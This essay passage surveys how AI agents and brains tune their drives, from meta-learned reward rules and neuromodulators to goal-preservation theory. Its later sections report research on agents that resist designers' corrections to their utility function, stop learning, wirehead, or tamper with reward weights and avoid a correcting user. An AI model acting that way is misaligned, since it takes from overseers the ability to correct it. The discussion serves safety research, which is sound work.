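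Some of the agents' predictions have no meaning fixed in advance. After training, these carried information about large upcoming rewards and about how random the agent's policy would soon be. A rule discovered on the 57 Atari games also worked in other games. Disco103 is a version trained on a wider range of environments. Lehman (2025) points out in *AI that develops its own algorithms* that performance rose with the number of distinct training environments.

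DiscoRL is closer to evolution than to Agent57, because the search shapes the learning rule over many agents' lives and a new agent then learns by that rule without changing it. Meta-gradients are only one way to search for such a rule. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) compares several and suggests using language models to help propose new rules. The temperature controllers of 2026 use outer scoring more narrowly, since they don't change the rewards.

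### Self-tuning without an overall score

An agent can also adjust its response to reward by a simple local rule. In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow gave eight rhesus monkeys a series of 344 problems. In each problem, food was always under the same one of two new objects, but the objects' positions varied. At first the monkeys learned each problem gradually, but by the end they usually needed only a single try and chose correctly on 97% of second trials.

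Torsell and Barrett, in *Learning How to Learn by Self-Tuning Reinforcement*, show how an agent could make this transition by changing the strength of its own reinforcement. The agent chooses options in proportion to their weights. Success adds an amount i to the weight of the chosen option, and failure subtracts an amount j. The agent then adjusts these amounts when it repeats a choice:

| Result of the previous choice | Result of repeating it | Adjustment |
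|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | Multiply i by 1.02 |
| Success | Failure | Multiply i by 0.98 |
| Failure | Failure | Multiply j by 1.02 |
| Failure | Success | Multiply j by 0.98 |

In Harlow's problems, what worked once always works again, so the amounts of reward and punishment both grow until a single result is enough to determine the agent's choice. The agent needs both. Without punishment, it learns nothing from a wrong guess on the first trial and has to guess again, which limits its average success on the second trial to 75%.

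Torsell and Barrett simulated 1,000 agents, each facing 1,000 problems of ten trials. Over the last hundred problems, the agents chose correctly 92.9% of the time, and the best possible average is 95% because the first choice is always a guess. But in 47 runs the success rate stayed below 90%, and in 45 of these the agent had learned to attend to position instead of the object and did no better than chance. The amounts i and j also control how fast attention shifts, so strong reinforcement may have made an early mistake harder to undo.

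*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) studies how rewards change across generations. Simulated creatures called Ents forage, reproduce and die in an artificial ecosystem. Their reward includes weighted terms for eating, reproducing and picking up useless coins. Under Bailey's algorithm, RULE, a mother compares how much reward she has collected from each source with the amount expected for her age. Her offspring inherit a higher weight for a source if she has collected more than expected, and a lower weight if she has collected less. The Ents share one policy, which keeps learning from all their rewards, so each Ent's inherited weights partly shape how all of them behave.

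Bailey started the coin weight at 0.3 and steadily increased the supply of coins. With fixed weights, all 80 populations died out, including those that kept learning, because the Ents spent too much time on coins and too little on food and reproduction. With RULE and no genetic evolution, 18 of 22 populations survived, and their average coin weight fell to between 0.03 and 0.04. The Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer gave up food or mating for them.

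The inheritance rule alone doesn't explain this. An Ent that finds unexpectedly many coins passes on a higher coin weight, whether or not the coins were useful, and in some family lines the weight did rise at first. But the keenest collectors had fewer offspring, so their weights spread less. This selection happened through survival and reproduction, which Bailey never wrote into a score for the algorithm to maximise.

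Selection sometimes worked too slowly. When coins were strongly poisonous, all 12 populations died out. With genetic evolution running, all 12 also died out when the coin supply rose at the faster of two rates, but 9 of 12 survived at the slower rate. When coins instead provided energy and improved fertility, the weight on coins rose to the maximum of 1 and the weight on eating fell from 0.3 to 0.13 or less.

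### Where these methods fail

A meta level that looks only a short way ahead can miss the value of a drive. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that methods for tuning settings within one lifetime usually look just one learning update ahead, and that looking several updates ahead can work better. In one version of the box simulation, food appeared only in the second half of the agent's life, so for the first 10,000 steps no behaviour could increase fitness. The best reward still favoured opening boxes, which gave the agent practice before it needed the skill. Singh and colleagues could find that reward because they scored whole lifetimes, whereas a one-update meta-gradient would have had no fitness to learn from during the first half.

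Agent57's bandit has a similar limitation. It credits a game played with high curiosity only with that game's own score, so it doesn't count any benefit to later games. To compensate, the copies of the agent that gather experience pick their pair of curiosity weight and discount factor at random half the time.

Adjusting both levels at once can also make learning unstable. When the discount factor changes, the agent's value estimates still reflect the old one. Xu and colleagues addressed this by giving the agent's networks the current discount factor as an input. Without that input, the median score fell from 267.9% to 183%, below the 211.9% the agent reached with no self-adjustment.

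Changing the curiosity weight causes a related problem. Badia and colleagues tested an agent in a room with one coin, where picking up the coin ended the game. The best plan was to take the coin at once if the agent had no curiosity, but to avoid it and keep exploring if the agent had a lot. A single network struggled to learn both plans as the curiosity weight increased. Using separate networks for the game reward and the novelty reward largely solved the problem.

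Even a stable meta level with a long horizon will optimize a badly chosen outer objective. In the box simulation, some reward functions led the agent to keep both boxes open more often than the best one did, but left it too little time to eat. If the researchers had counted open boxes as fitness, their search would have selected those reward functions. Likewise, if the outer objective in the example of waiting for a reward used a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99, the meta-gradient would be −0.15 instead of 0.39. The agent would lower its discount factor and learn to take the smaller reward faster.

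In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the agent could learn its own discount factor, but people still had to choose the outer discount factor used to evaluate what it learned. Raising the outer factor from 0.99 to 0.995 increased the agent's score from 233.2% to 267.9% when games began from human positions, but lowered it from 280.9% to 275.5% when they began with idle moves.

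## How brains adjust the strength of drives

Natural selection supplies an animal's outer score, but it acts across generations. Within a single life, and sometimes within minutes, the brain has to change how strongly the animal pursues food, how hard it works and how long it waits. Neuroscientists have looked for what controls these changes mainly among the neuromodulators. These are chemicals, such as dopamine, that small groups of cells deep in the brain release over wide areas, where they change how other cells respond.

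### One chemical for each setting

A learning program's discount factor or temperature affects everything the program does, and a chemical that reaches most of the brain could play the same role. In *Metalearning and Neuromodulation* (2002), the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that each of four neuromodulators represents one such quantity. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a teaching text from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, describes the proposal and some later findings.

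| Neuromodulator | What it carries, according to Doya | Other findings and theories |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Prediction error | Recordings of dopamine cells match this signal |
| Serotonin | Discount factor γ | Serotonin cells fire more while rats wait for food or water, and activating them promotes waiting |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature β | Short bursts may favour the best option, steady firing may favour exploration |
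| Acetylcholine | Learning rate | It helps animals learn from new sensory input |

In this scheme, only serotonin and noradrenaline carry motivational settings. The learning rate does not count as a motivational setting, and the prediction error, which is the difference between an outcome and what the animal expected, is a signal rather than a setting.

The serotonin row has direct experimental support, but serotonin seems to do other things too. Serotonin cells are also involved when animals switch to a new choice after the rewards have changed. In a 2021 model by Grossman and colleagues, these cells help set the learning rate, a role Doya had assigned to acetylcholine. *An effect of serotonergic stimulation on learning rates for rewards* also reports a change in learning rates, which became apparent after long gaps between trials.

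If bursts of firing in noradrenaline neurons make choices more consistent and steady firing makes them more random, β depends on the pattern of noradrenaline release as well as the amount.

### Drug tests in people

*Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* (Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) combined 107 placebo-controlled drug studies of healthy volunteers, 68 on dopamine and 39 on serotonin. The table shows the effect of raising each chemical, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

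| Behaviour | Dopamine | Serotonin |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from reward, or sensitivity to it | 0.26 (0.11 to 0.40) | No clear effect |
| Vigour in pursuing reward | 0.32 (0.11 to 0.54) | No clear effect |
| Discounting of reward | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.01) | −0.35 (−0.67 to −0.02) |
| Learning from punishment, or sensitivity to it | No clear effect | 0.32 (0.05 to 0.59) |

The serotonin result for discounting fits Doya's proposal, although the interval only just excludes zero. All the serotonin studies in that row offered people a choice between sooner and later rewards, so a higher discount factor would explain the result. The proposal does not predict the links between serotonin and punishment or between dopamine and vigour.

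Some of the dopamine results depend on how the researchers classified the drugs. At low doses, some drugs that normally imitate dopamine are thought to reduce its release, so Mkrtchian and colleagues reversed the sign of those studies' effects. When they classified every drug by its usual action instead, their conclusions about reward learning and discounting changed, but their conclusion about vigour did not. The first row also mixes reward sensitivity with learning rate, which Huys and colleagues separated. The few dopamine studies that had estimated the two separately showed no clear pattern.

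Cook, Swart and colleagues (2019), in *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning*, tested whether methylphenidate, a drug that slows the removal of dopamine and noradrenaline, could change how people adjust their learning rate. The 102 participants chose repeatedly between a blue box and a green one on two days, once with the drug and once with a placebo. The odds of winning stayed constant for 50 to 60 trials in stable phases but changed every 10 to 30 trials in volatile ones. The learning rate should be higher in volatile phases because recent outcomes are more informative about the current odds there.

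| | Learning rate, stable | Learning rate, volatile |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Methylphenidate | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Best for this task | 0.16 | 0.21 |

On placebo, people did not adjust their learning rate to the phase. On the drug, they adjusted it by about the right amount, though the rate remained too high in both phases. Their accuracy stayed at 69%. The inverse temperature did not change significantly either, although on Doya's account a drug that raises noradrenaline should change it. This is only weak evidence against his account, because the drug acts on two chemicals at once.

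*Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance* reports that methamphetamine, another stimulant, reduced how much a surprising outcome affected the learning rate. Both stimulants therefore seem to act on the rule that adjusts the learning rate, and Doya's table has no entry for such a rule.

To adjust itself well, an agent also needs to know how well it is doing. In *Noradrenergic and Dopaminergic modulation of meta-cognition and meta-control*, Ershadmanesh, Rajabi and colleagues (2025) gave 30 volunteers propranolol, which weakens the effects of noradrenaline, and asked them to rate their confidence in simple visual judgements. Their confidence seemed to track their accuracy less well than on placebo. However, the main group analysis gave only an 81% probability of a decline, and an earlier study of the same drug had found an improvement.

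### A model that chooses how much to boost itself

Silvetti, Vassena and colleagues (2018), in *Dorsal anterior cingulate-brainstem ensemble as a reinforcement meta-learner*, built a model of a brain that learns to set its own neuromodulator levels. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, exchanges signals with two groups of brainstem cells, one that releases dopamine and one that releases noradrenaline. In the model, called the Reinforcement Meta-Learner, the cingulate has a base-level action module that picks actions in the world and a meta-level boosting module that picks a boost b, a whole number from 1 to 10. The boosting module learns by trial and error which boost works best in each situation.

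A higher boost increases the dopamine signal that the action module learns from, so rewards have more effect. It also increases noradrenaline, which makes effort seem cheaper:

net value of an action = learned value − effort cost / b

The boosting module is the part that decides on b, and it learns from a separate score. On a rewarded trial,

score = reward − 0.15 × b

and on an unrewarded trial the score is zero. Suppose a hard option has a reward of 4 and an effort cost of 6, while an easy one has a reward of 2 and an effort cost of 1. To keep the example simple, let the action module be greedy and let its learned values equal the rewards.

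| Boost | Net value, hard option | Net value, easy option | Choice | Boosting module's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1 | Easy | 1.85 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.67 | Hard | 3.55 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 1.9 | Hard | 2.50 |

The best boost is 3, the lowest one that gets the agent to take the hard option. If the boosting module learned from the amplified dopamine signal and had no penalty for boosting, it would have an incentive to choose 10 every time. The module's actual score counts only the reward and the boosting penalty, not the effort. At a boost of 1, the agent values the hard option at −2 and would turn it down, so the higher boost makes things worse by the agent's original evaluation.

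The model sets its learning rate without choosing it. The noradrenaline cells compare how much the agent's value estimates have moved with how large its prediction errors have been:

learning rate = (recent change in value estimate)² / (average recent error)²

The result must be between 0.2 and 1. In a noisy but stable world, errors are large but the estimates stay steady, so the rate is low. When the world changes, the estimates change too and the rate rises.

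Silvetti and colleagues ran the model on several tasks with one set of parameters and compared it with published data:

- The learning rate rose when the odds kept changing but not when they were merely uncertain, as in people.
- The intact model usually worked harder for a larger reward. After simulated damage to its dopamine supply or its cingulate, it took the easy option more often or did nothing, and rats with similar damage also came to prefer the easy option.
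- When both options became equally hard, the model with reduced dopamine again preferred the larger reward, but it often refused to do either task.
- In a memory task with one, four or six items, the boost rose with the number of items. Human cingulate activity also rises with mental effort.

The model also learned a chain of three choices with a reward only at the end, and got the first one right 77% of the time. It had learned to boost dopamine during the chain, which kept the intermediate cues rewarding. When it was only shown a similar sequence of cues, boosting could not increase its reward, so it boosted less and the earliest cue had almost no effect. Silvetti and colleagues propose this as a mechanism for intrinsic motivation.

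The comparisons with animals and people are qualitative, so they show that the model behaves similarly but not how closely it fits. The temperature and the discount factor stay fixed. In the model, dopamine affects behaviour only through learning, whereas dopamine drugs can change how vigorously an animal acts almost immediately.

### The cost of being slow

In *Tonic dopamine*, Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006) explain the immediate effect by distinguishing dopamine's short bursts from its background (tonic) level. In their theory, the bursts signal prediction errors and the tonic level signals the average reward per second, R.

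A rat in their model chooses both an action and how many seconds, L, to spend on it. Hurrying costs energy, an amount c/L. Taking longer costs time in which the rat could have been earning reward at the average rate, an amount R × L. The best L makes the sum of the two as small as possible:

L = √(c/R)

If c is 4 and the average reward rate is 1, the rat should take 2 seconds. If the rate rises to 4, it should take 1 second. (The formula is exact when food depends on the number of lever presses; when food also depends on time, a higher R still means faster action.)

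The reward for the action itself does not appear in the formula. A hungry rat should therefore do everything faster, including grooming, because food is worth more to it and it gives up more value with every second away from the lever. If the rat goes from being hungry to being thirsty, the tonic signal can set its speed at once, before it has learned which action brings water.

Niv and colleagues simulated a loss of dopamine by cutting the reported reward rate by 60%, which makes the best L about 58% longer. The model then pressed the lever much less often when each pellet required many presses, but only slightly less often when it required one. Rats with damaged dopamine supplies show the same pattern. In the model, each press is slower on both schedules, but the overall press rate falls only slightly on the easy one because the animal spends most of the session eating, which dopamine loss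 doesn't slow down.

*What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes a supporting experiment in people by Beierholm and colleagues. Volunteers responded faster when the average reward rate was higher, and L-DOPA, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine, strengthened this link. According to *Computational Modeling of Parkinson's Disease Across Scales*, patients with Parkinson's disease, who lose dopamine cells, move as though they underestimated what they lose by taking longer.

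But *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) reports evidence against the theory. The researchers used two tasks, one in which exerting more force saved time and one in which it earned more reward without saving any. L-DOPA increased force only in the second task, where saving time could not have been the reason. So dopamine does seem to affect vigour, but perhaps by changing how much effort a reward is worth.

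### Rewards that depend on need

Niv and colleagues assumed that food is worth more to a hungry rat. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive this from the body's need to keep quantities such as temperature and blood sugar near a set point. They use the word "drive" for the body's overall distance from its set points:

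D = (Σ |set point − current level|ⁿ)^(1/m), with the sum running over all the regulated quantities

The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces this distance:

reward = D before − D after

For a single need with n = 4 and m = 2, D is the deficit squared. The animal eats two units of food in each case.

| Deficit before eating | D before | D after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 64 | 36 |
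| 4 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The food is worth three times as much to the hungrier animal, and it is a punishment to a full one. The threefold difference depends on n being larger than m. If n and m were equal, D would be the deficit, and the food would be worth 2 in both of the first two rows.

One need can also suppress another. If the animal with a food deficit of 4 also has a water deficit of 10, eating reduces D only from 101.3 to 100.1, so the food is worth 1.2 instead of the 12 it was worth without the water deficit. The relative weights of the two drives have shifted a great deal, although no meta level chose new ones. The hungry animal and the full one also share the same standard of what is good, since both are better off nearer the set point.

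Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises these rewards also keeps its body as stable as possible, provided it discounts the future. In discrete steps, with Dₜ for the distance at step t, the argument runs as follows:

1. The total discounted reward is (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …
2. Collecting the terms for each distance gives D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).
3. The animal can't change D₀, its starting distance. So the behaviour that maximises the total reward is the one that minimises the discounted sum of later distances.

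Without discounting, γ = 1 and the second term disappears, so only the start and the end matter. An animal would earn 10 whether it went straight from a distance of 10 to 0 or drifted out to 20 first. With γ = 0.9, the direct route still earns 10, but the detour earns −10 + 0.9 × 20 = 8. Such a detour could kill a real animal, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards.

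The model also explains why animals sometimes act before a need arises. Alcohol lowers body temperature, and animals that regularly received a signal before an alcohol injection learned to warm themselves when the signal came. On the first day without alcohol, they still warmed themselves, and their temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent learned the same response because doing so reduced its total deviation from normal temperature over the day.

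An animal has to act before it has digested its food, so its brain must estimate what the food will do for the body. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain bases this estimate on taste and smell. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach, although water by either route quenched their thirst. The estimate can be wrong, as when animals work for saccharin, which tastes nourishing but contains no calories. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin gave their agent a bonus for eating very tasty food, regardless of need, and the agent then settled above its set point.

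Later researchers have applied the model to cocaine use and to appetite for salt. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to observe the distance D in the brain. Some neural activity seems to track the body's state, but it may not represent D.

### Getting used to good things

People also get used to rewards that aren't limited by a bodily set point, such as money or status. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker explain this by treating happiness as a measuring instrument that evolved to guide choices. In their model, happiness has a fixed maximum and minimum, and a person cannot tell two options apart if the difference in expected happiness is too small.

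Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 100, a forager notices only differences in happiness of at least 5, and a day's food can range from 0 to 1,000 units. Two hunting grounds yield 400 and 420. If the scale covers the whole range evenly, they produce happiness of 40 and 42, and the forager can't tell which is better. If the scale covers only yields from 350 to 450, they produce 50 and 70, and the choice is easy. But if the forager moves to richer land with yields of 800 and 820, both produce 100, so the scale has to move as well.

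In Rayo and Becker's model, which takes this to its limit, the best scale has a single step, and happiness jumps from its minimum to its maximum when an outcome passes a benchmark. The benchmark should match what the person can currently achieve, so it rises after success and when similar people do well. Happiness therefore keeps returning to its long-run average, even though the person chooses better by evolution's standard. DreamerV3 also keeps its signals usable as circumstances change, but it does so by rescaling its returns by their recent range, not by comparing them with a benchmark.

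Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, simulated learning agents to see whether such comparisons help. Their agents learned from a reward with three terms:

reward = w₁ × task reward + w₂ × (task reward − expected reward) + w₃ × (task reward − aspiration level)

The best weights were those that led agents to collect the most task reward, an outside score like the one in the worm simulation of Singh and colleagues. Agents that compared their rewards with an aspiration level learned faster and collected more task reward, partly because the comparison encourages exploration. Suppose untried actions start with a value of 0 and the first action the agent tries gives a reward of 2. A greedy agent that learns from the task reward alone may repeat that action forever. If it learns only from the comparison with an aspiration level of 5, the same action scores −3, so the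 agent tries something else. Prior expectations also helped, especially when rewards were rare or the environment changed.

The better learners were less happy, if happiness means the total reward they experienced. Comparison could also hurt performance when agents had too many similar options, or when it went unchecked and left them dissatisfied with good ones. The simulations used simple artificial environments, so they make it plausible that adaptation helps a learner but can't establish why it evolved in humans.

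### What an organism can change on purpose

Effort is the setting people can most obviously change at will. Someone can decide to concentrate harder on an arithmetic problem, and the boosting module models how the brain might weigh that decision. The module does not need awareness, though, because it only learns which boosts have been worthwhile.

Most of the other settings adjust without anyone deciding to change them. Hunger changes the value of food, a richer environment quickens the pace, and past success raises the benchmark for the next reward. Patience can shift this way too. *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence* reports that people gave up waiting sooner when money came at a high rate or when they received calories.

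People can still influence these settings indirectly, by changing the conditions that determine them. For example, they can eat before they go shopping, or spend less time comparing themselves with richer neighbours. Drugs can also change the settings, but imprecisely, since raising dopamine seems to affect reward learning, vigour and discounting at once. None of these methods lets a person choose a setting freely. Similarly, a hungry animal can reduce its deficit by eating, but it can't stop being hungry by lowering its set point to its current level.

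## Whether an agent would choose to keep its drives as they are

If a hungry animal could lower its own set point, it would stop being hungry, but it would also stop looking for food. The change would leave it worse off by the preferences it has while hungry. The same reasoning applies to any agent that evaluates changes by its current preferences. A future self with different drives would usually do less of what the agent wants now, so the agent has a reason to keep its drives.

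### The preservation argument

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber used this idea in his design for the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its utility function, the rule that assigns a number to each possible course of events. The machine makes a rewrite only after proving that it is useful according to its present utility function. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal-seeking system would protect its utility function. In his example, from Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess-playing robot would resist a change that made it want to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. The robot would resist even without any attachment to its drives, as long as it could see that its drive for chess leads it to play chess.

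Suppose a good is worth 3 to an agent and takes 1 unit of effort to get, for a net gain of 2. Before deciding whether to work, the agent can reset what the good is worth to it. If it lowered that value to 0.5, the good would no longer justify the effort and the agent would choose not to work. By its present preferences, it would then gain 0 instead of 2, so it rejects the change.

If the agent instead reset the worth to 1.5 or 10, it would still work, and by its present preferences it would still gain 2. Any worth above 1 leads to the same behaviour here, so the argument gives the agent a reason to keep a drive's strength unchanged only when a change would affect its choices.

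An agent that faces many trade-offs has more reason to keep a drive at its exact strength. Suppose the effort required varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 5. The agent works whenever the effort is less than the value it has set on the work.

| Worth after the reset | Average daily gain, judged by the original worth of 3 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
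| 3 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.80 |

With a weight of 2 on the good, the agent stays idle on some days when the good is worth the effort, and with a weight of 4 it works on some days when it isn't. Only a weight of 3 gives the best result, but a greedy agent could still double the weights on both the good and the effort without getting a worse result.

### Hibbard's proposition

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned the argument into a proof. After each history of actions and observations, the agent's policy picks both an action and the policy that will be in charge next. The value of a policy is

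value = utility now + γ × expected value of the policy it picks, after the action it picks

The agent chooses the action and next policy with the highest value. Hibbard proves that it always keeps its current policy under three assumptions: the discount factor γ is constant, nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program, and the agent changes policy only if the new one is strictly better.

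The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some point another policy had a strictly higher value than the agent could get by keeping its own. Then the other policy must do better after at least one possible next observation. But after that observation, the agent's own policy gives the best available combination of action and next policy, and the other policy's combination is one of those available, so the other policy can't do better.

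The proposition covers the discount factor as well as the utility function, because changing either one means choosing a different policy. In the earlier choice between a small reward now and a larger one in ten steps, neither a patient agent nor an impatient one would change its discount factor, because each would be worse off as measured by its current one. The impatient agent in the meta-gradient example raised its discount factor only because the result was evaluated with an outer objective that discounted future rewards less.

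An agent that keeps its drives can still improve its beliefs. Hibbard points out that the agent can't assess a better prediction model by looking ahead with its old one. It has to learn the better model from past observations, and its design already includes that kind of learning.

The preservation argument doesn't protect temperature, since a softmax agent with correct value estimates gains by its present preferences when it lowers it.

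### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Hibbard's result depends partly on his rule that the agent changes only for a strict improvement. Without that rule, the agent could switch between policies it considers equally good. Everitt, Filan and colleagues dropped the rule in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and compared three ways an agent might evaluate a change.

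At each step, the agent in this model chooses an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. It can choose any function with values between 0 and 1. Real agents have less freedom, but a proof that an agent with complete freedom makes no harmful changes also covers them.

Let uₜ be the utility function at step t, and hₜ everything that has happened up to then. A hedonistic agent judges each future event by the utility function it will have by that time:

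value = expected sum of uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γuₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + …

An ignorant agent and a realistic agent both judge the whole future by their present utility function:

value = expected sum of uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …

The ignorant agent assumes that it will keep following its present policy however it changes itself, while the realistic agent predicts what it would do after the change.

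Applied to the good that costs 1 unit of effort and starts out worth 3, the three evaluations give these values for a single future decision:

| Worth after the reset | Would the agent work? | Hedonistic value | Ignorant value | Realistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | Yes | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Yes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | Yes | 9 | 2 | 2 |

The hedonistic agent wants the highest worth it can set. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the rows, so it might choose 0.5 by accident. The realistic agent rejects 0.5 and has no preference among the rest.

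Everitt and colleagues prove that the hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that equals 1 whatever happens. This gives it a value of 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which no policy can beat because utility never exceeds 1. They imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to replace its utility function in this way. The program then has no reason to play well. At worst, its only goal is to survive so that it can keep receiving maximal utility.

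For the ignorant agent, two policies that take the same actions in the world have the same value even if they change the agent in different ways. By definition, the value depends on how the present utility function scores events and which actions the present policy chooses, so a new utility function does not affect it. The agent doesn't want to change itself but takes no care to avoid it, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's proposition also holds for ignorant agents. Such an agent sees no difference between these policies, so it stays as it is if it switches only for a strict improvement.

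For the realistic agent, the theorem is that if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts acts equally well by the original utility function. The proof goes step by step:

1. The first policy acts optimally, by assumption.
2. Suppose the policy at step t also acts optimally, and consider a successor that would act worse than the first policy after some possible observation.
3. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so choosing this successor has a strictly lower expected value than going back to the first policy.
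4. An optimal policy therefore doesn't choose it, and the policy at step t + 1 acts optimally too.

The theorem requires that neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs about the world depend on its changes to itself. It allows harmless changes, such as faster code or a reset from 3 to 10 in the single-decision example. It concerns only the agent's utility function, so the chess program could still wirehead by tampering with the chessboard software that reports its wins.

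A realistic agent protects a bad utility function as firmly as a good one. If its designers made a mistake, it will resist their corrections. If they meant it to learn its values by updating its utility function, it may prefer to stop learning. Everitt and colleagues add that it may also modify itself to stop exploring, because common exploration methods lower its expected utility according to its current beliefs.

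### Current-reward-function optimisation

An agent that plans ahead with a model of the world can apply current-preference evaluation directly: it simulates possible futures and scores them all with the reward function it has now. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this current-reward-function optimisation and trace it to Schmidhuber. Let Sₜ be the state of the world at step t and Θₜ the reward parameters, such as the weights of the drives. At step k, the two designs add up different rewards:

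standard agent: R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

current-reward-function agent: R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

A causal influence diagram shows the difference. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward, and even then it may not have one.

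Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw the simplest version. In the standard agent's diagram, one path runs

first action → second reward parameters → second reward

so the agent may gain by changing its reward function. In the current-reward-function diagram, the arrows into every reward start from the first parameters. Those were already in place before the first action, so the agent can't influence them and the path disappears.

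A longer path can remain, though:

first action → second reward parameters → second action → third state → third reward

Changing an agent's drives changes what it does next, which affects the world. An agent that takes this effect into account is the realistic agent again, and it has a reason to preserve its reward function. An agent can instead plan as if its present reward function will determine all its later actions, in which case it has no reason to preserve the function or to change it.

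The 2019 analysis by Everitt and colleagues illustrates this with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds to count +1 and rocks −1, but the agent starts with a reward function that mistakenly favours rocks. If it passes the user, the user corrects both weights. The agent can also step on two special tiles that flip the weights between −1 and +1. The optimal behaviour for each design is as follows:

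| Design | What the agent does about its weights | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Current reward function, allowing for changes in its later actions | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Current reward function, ignoring changes in its later actions | Leaves the tiles alone but doesn't avoid the user | Diamonds |

The second agent keeps the wrong drives. The third ends up with the right drives because it doesn't consider how the correction will affect its plans. It may behave inconsistently as a result, for example by moving rocks into the goal area and later clearing them out to make room for diamonds. Designers who worry mainly about accidental changes would prefer the second design, and those who expect to make corrections would prefer the third.

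The diagrams also depend on assumptions about what the reward function can affect. For instance, if other agents can see the reward function and respond to it, changing it may satisfy the agent's current preferences better than keeping it.

### Learning algorithms that fail the conditions

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, list three conditions for the preservation theorem and note which kinds of learning agent violate them:

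- The agent must use a model to predict future events and judge them by its present utility function. Model-free agents, which learn values directly from the rewards they receive, do not.
- It must predict how a change to itself would affect its later behaviour. Q-learning, a common algorithm, does not.
- Its reward function must not itself favour changes. A reward function that the agent learns from data might.

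Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, explain the problem with Q-learning. They study agents whose intended actions sometimes differ from the ones they carry out, because of damage or because a supervisor steps in. Q-learning and another common algorithm, Sarsa, estimate the value of an action from different targets:

Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

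Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Suppose a robot can reach an object by a short route or by a longer one that reduces its reward by 1. Grasping the object earns a reward of 10, but the short route damages the arm so that 80% of grasp attempts fail. Ignoring discounting, the short route is worth 2 on average and the long one 9. Sarsa learns from what happens after the damage, so it can learn to take the long route. Q-learning calculates values as if the best next action will always be available, so it values the short route at 10 and takes it.

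Whether an agent ignores damage depends on whether its learning target reflects the change. An earlier explanation was that Sarsa learns about the policy it is following (on-policy learning) while Q-learning learns about a different one (off-policy learning), but Langlois and Everitt show that this distinction doesn't predict the result. If Sarsa is on-policy but learns from an action drawn from its intended policy instead of the action it carried out, it ignores damage just as Q-learning does.

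Ignoring changes can also be useful, since it lets a supervisor interrupt a Q-learning agent without teaching it to avoid interruptions. But Q-learning gives the agent no reason to protect its drives, and if the agent is trained on rewards from an altered reward function, it will adapt to them.

Agent57 and the language models that set their own temperature don't meet the theorem's conditions either. They choose settings according to an outside score, whereas the theorem requires an agent to predict its later behaviour and judge it by its present preferences.

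### How small errors can grow

The theorem on realistic agents also assumes perfect optimisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, analyse an agent whose initial plan may fall short of the best one by up to ε. With utility between 0 and 1 at each step, the most any agent can expect is 1/(1 − γ). They prove that at step t, the agent's policy may do worse than its original policy would from then on by as much as

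min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

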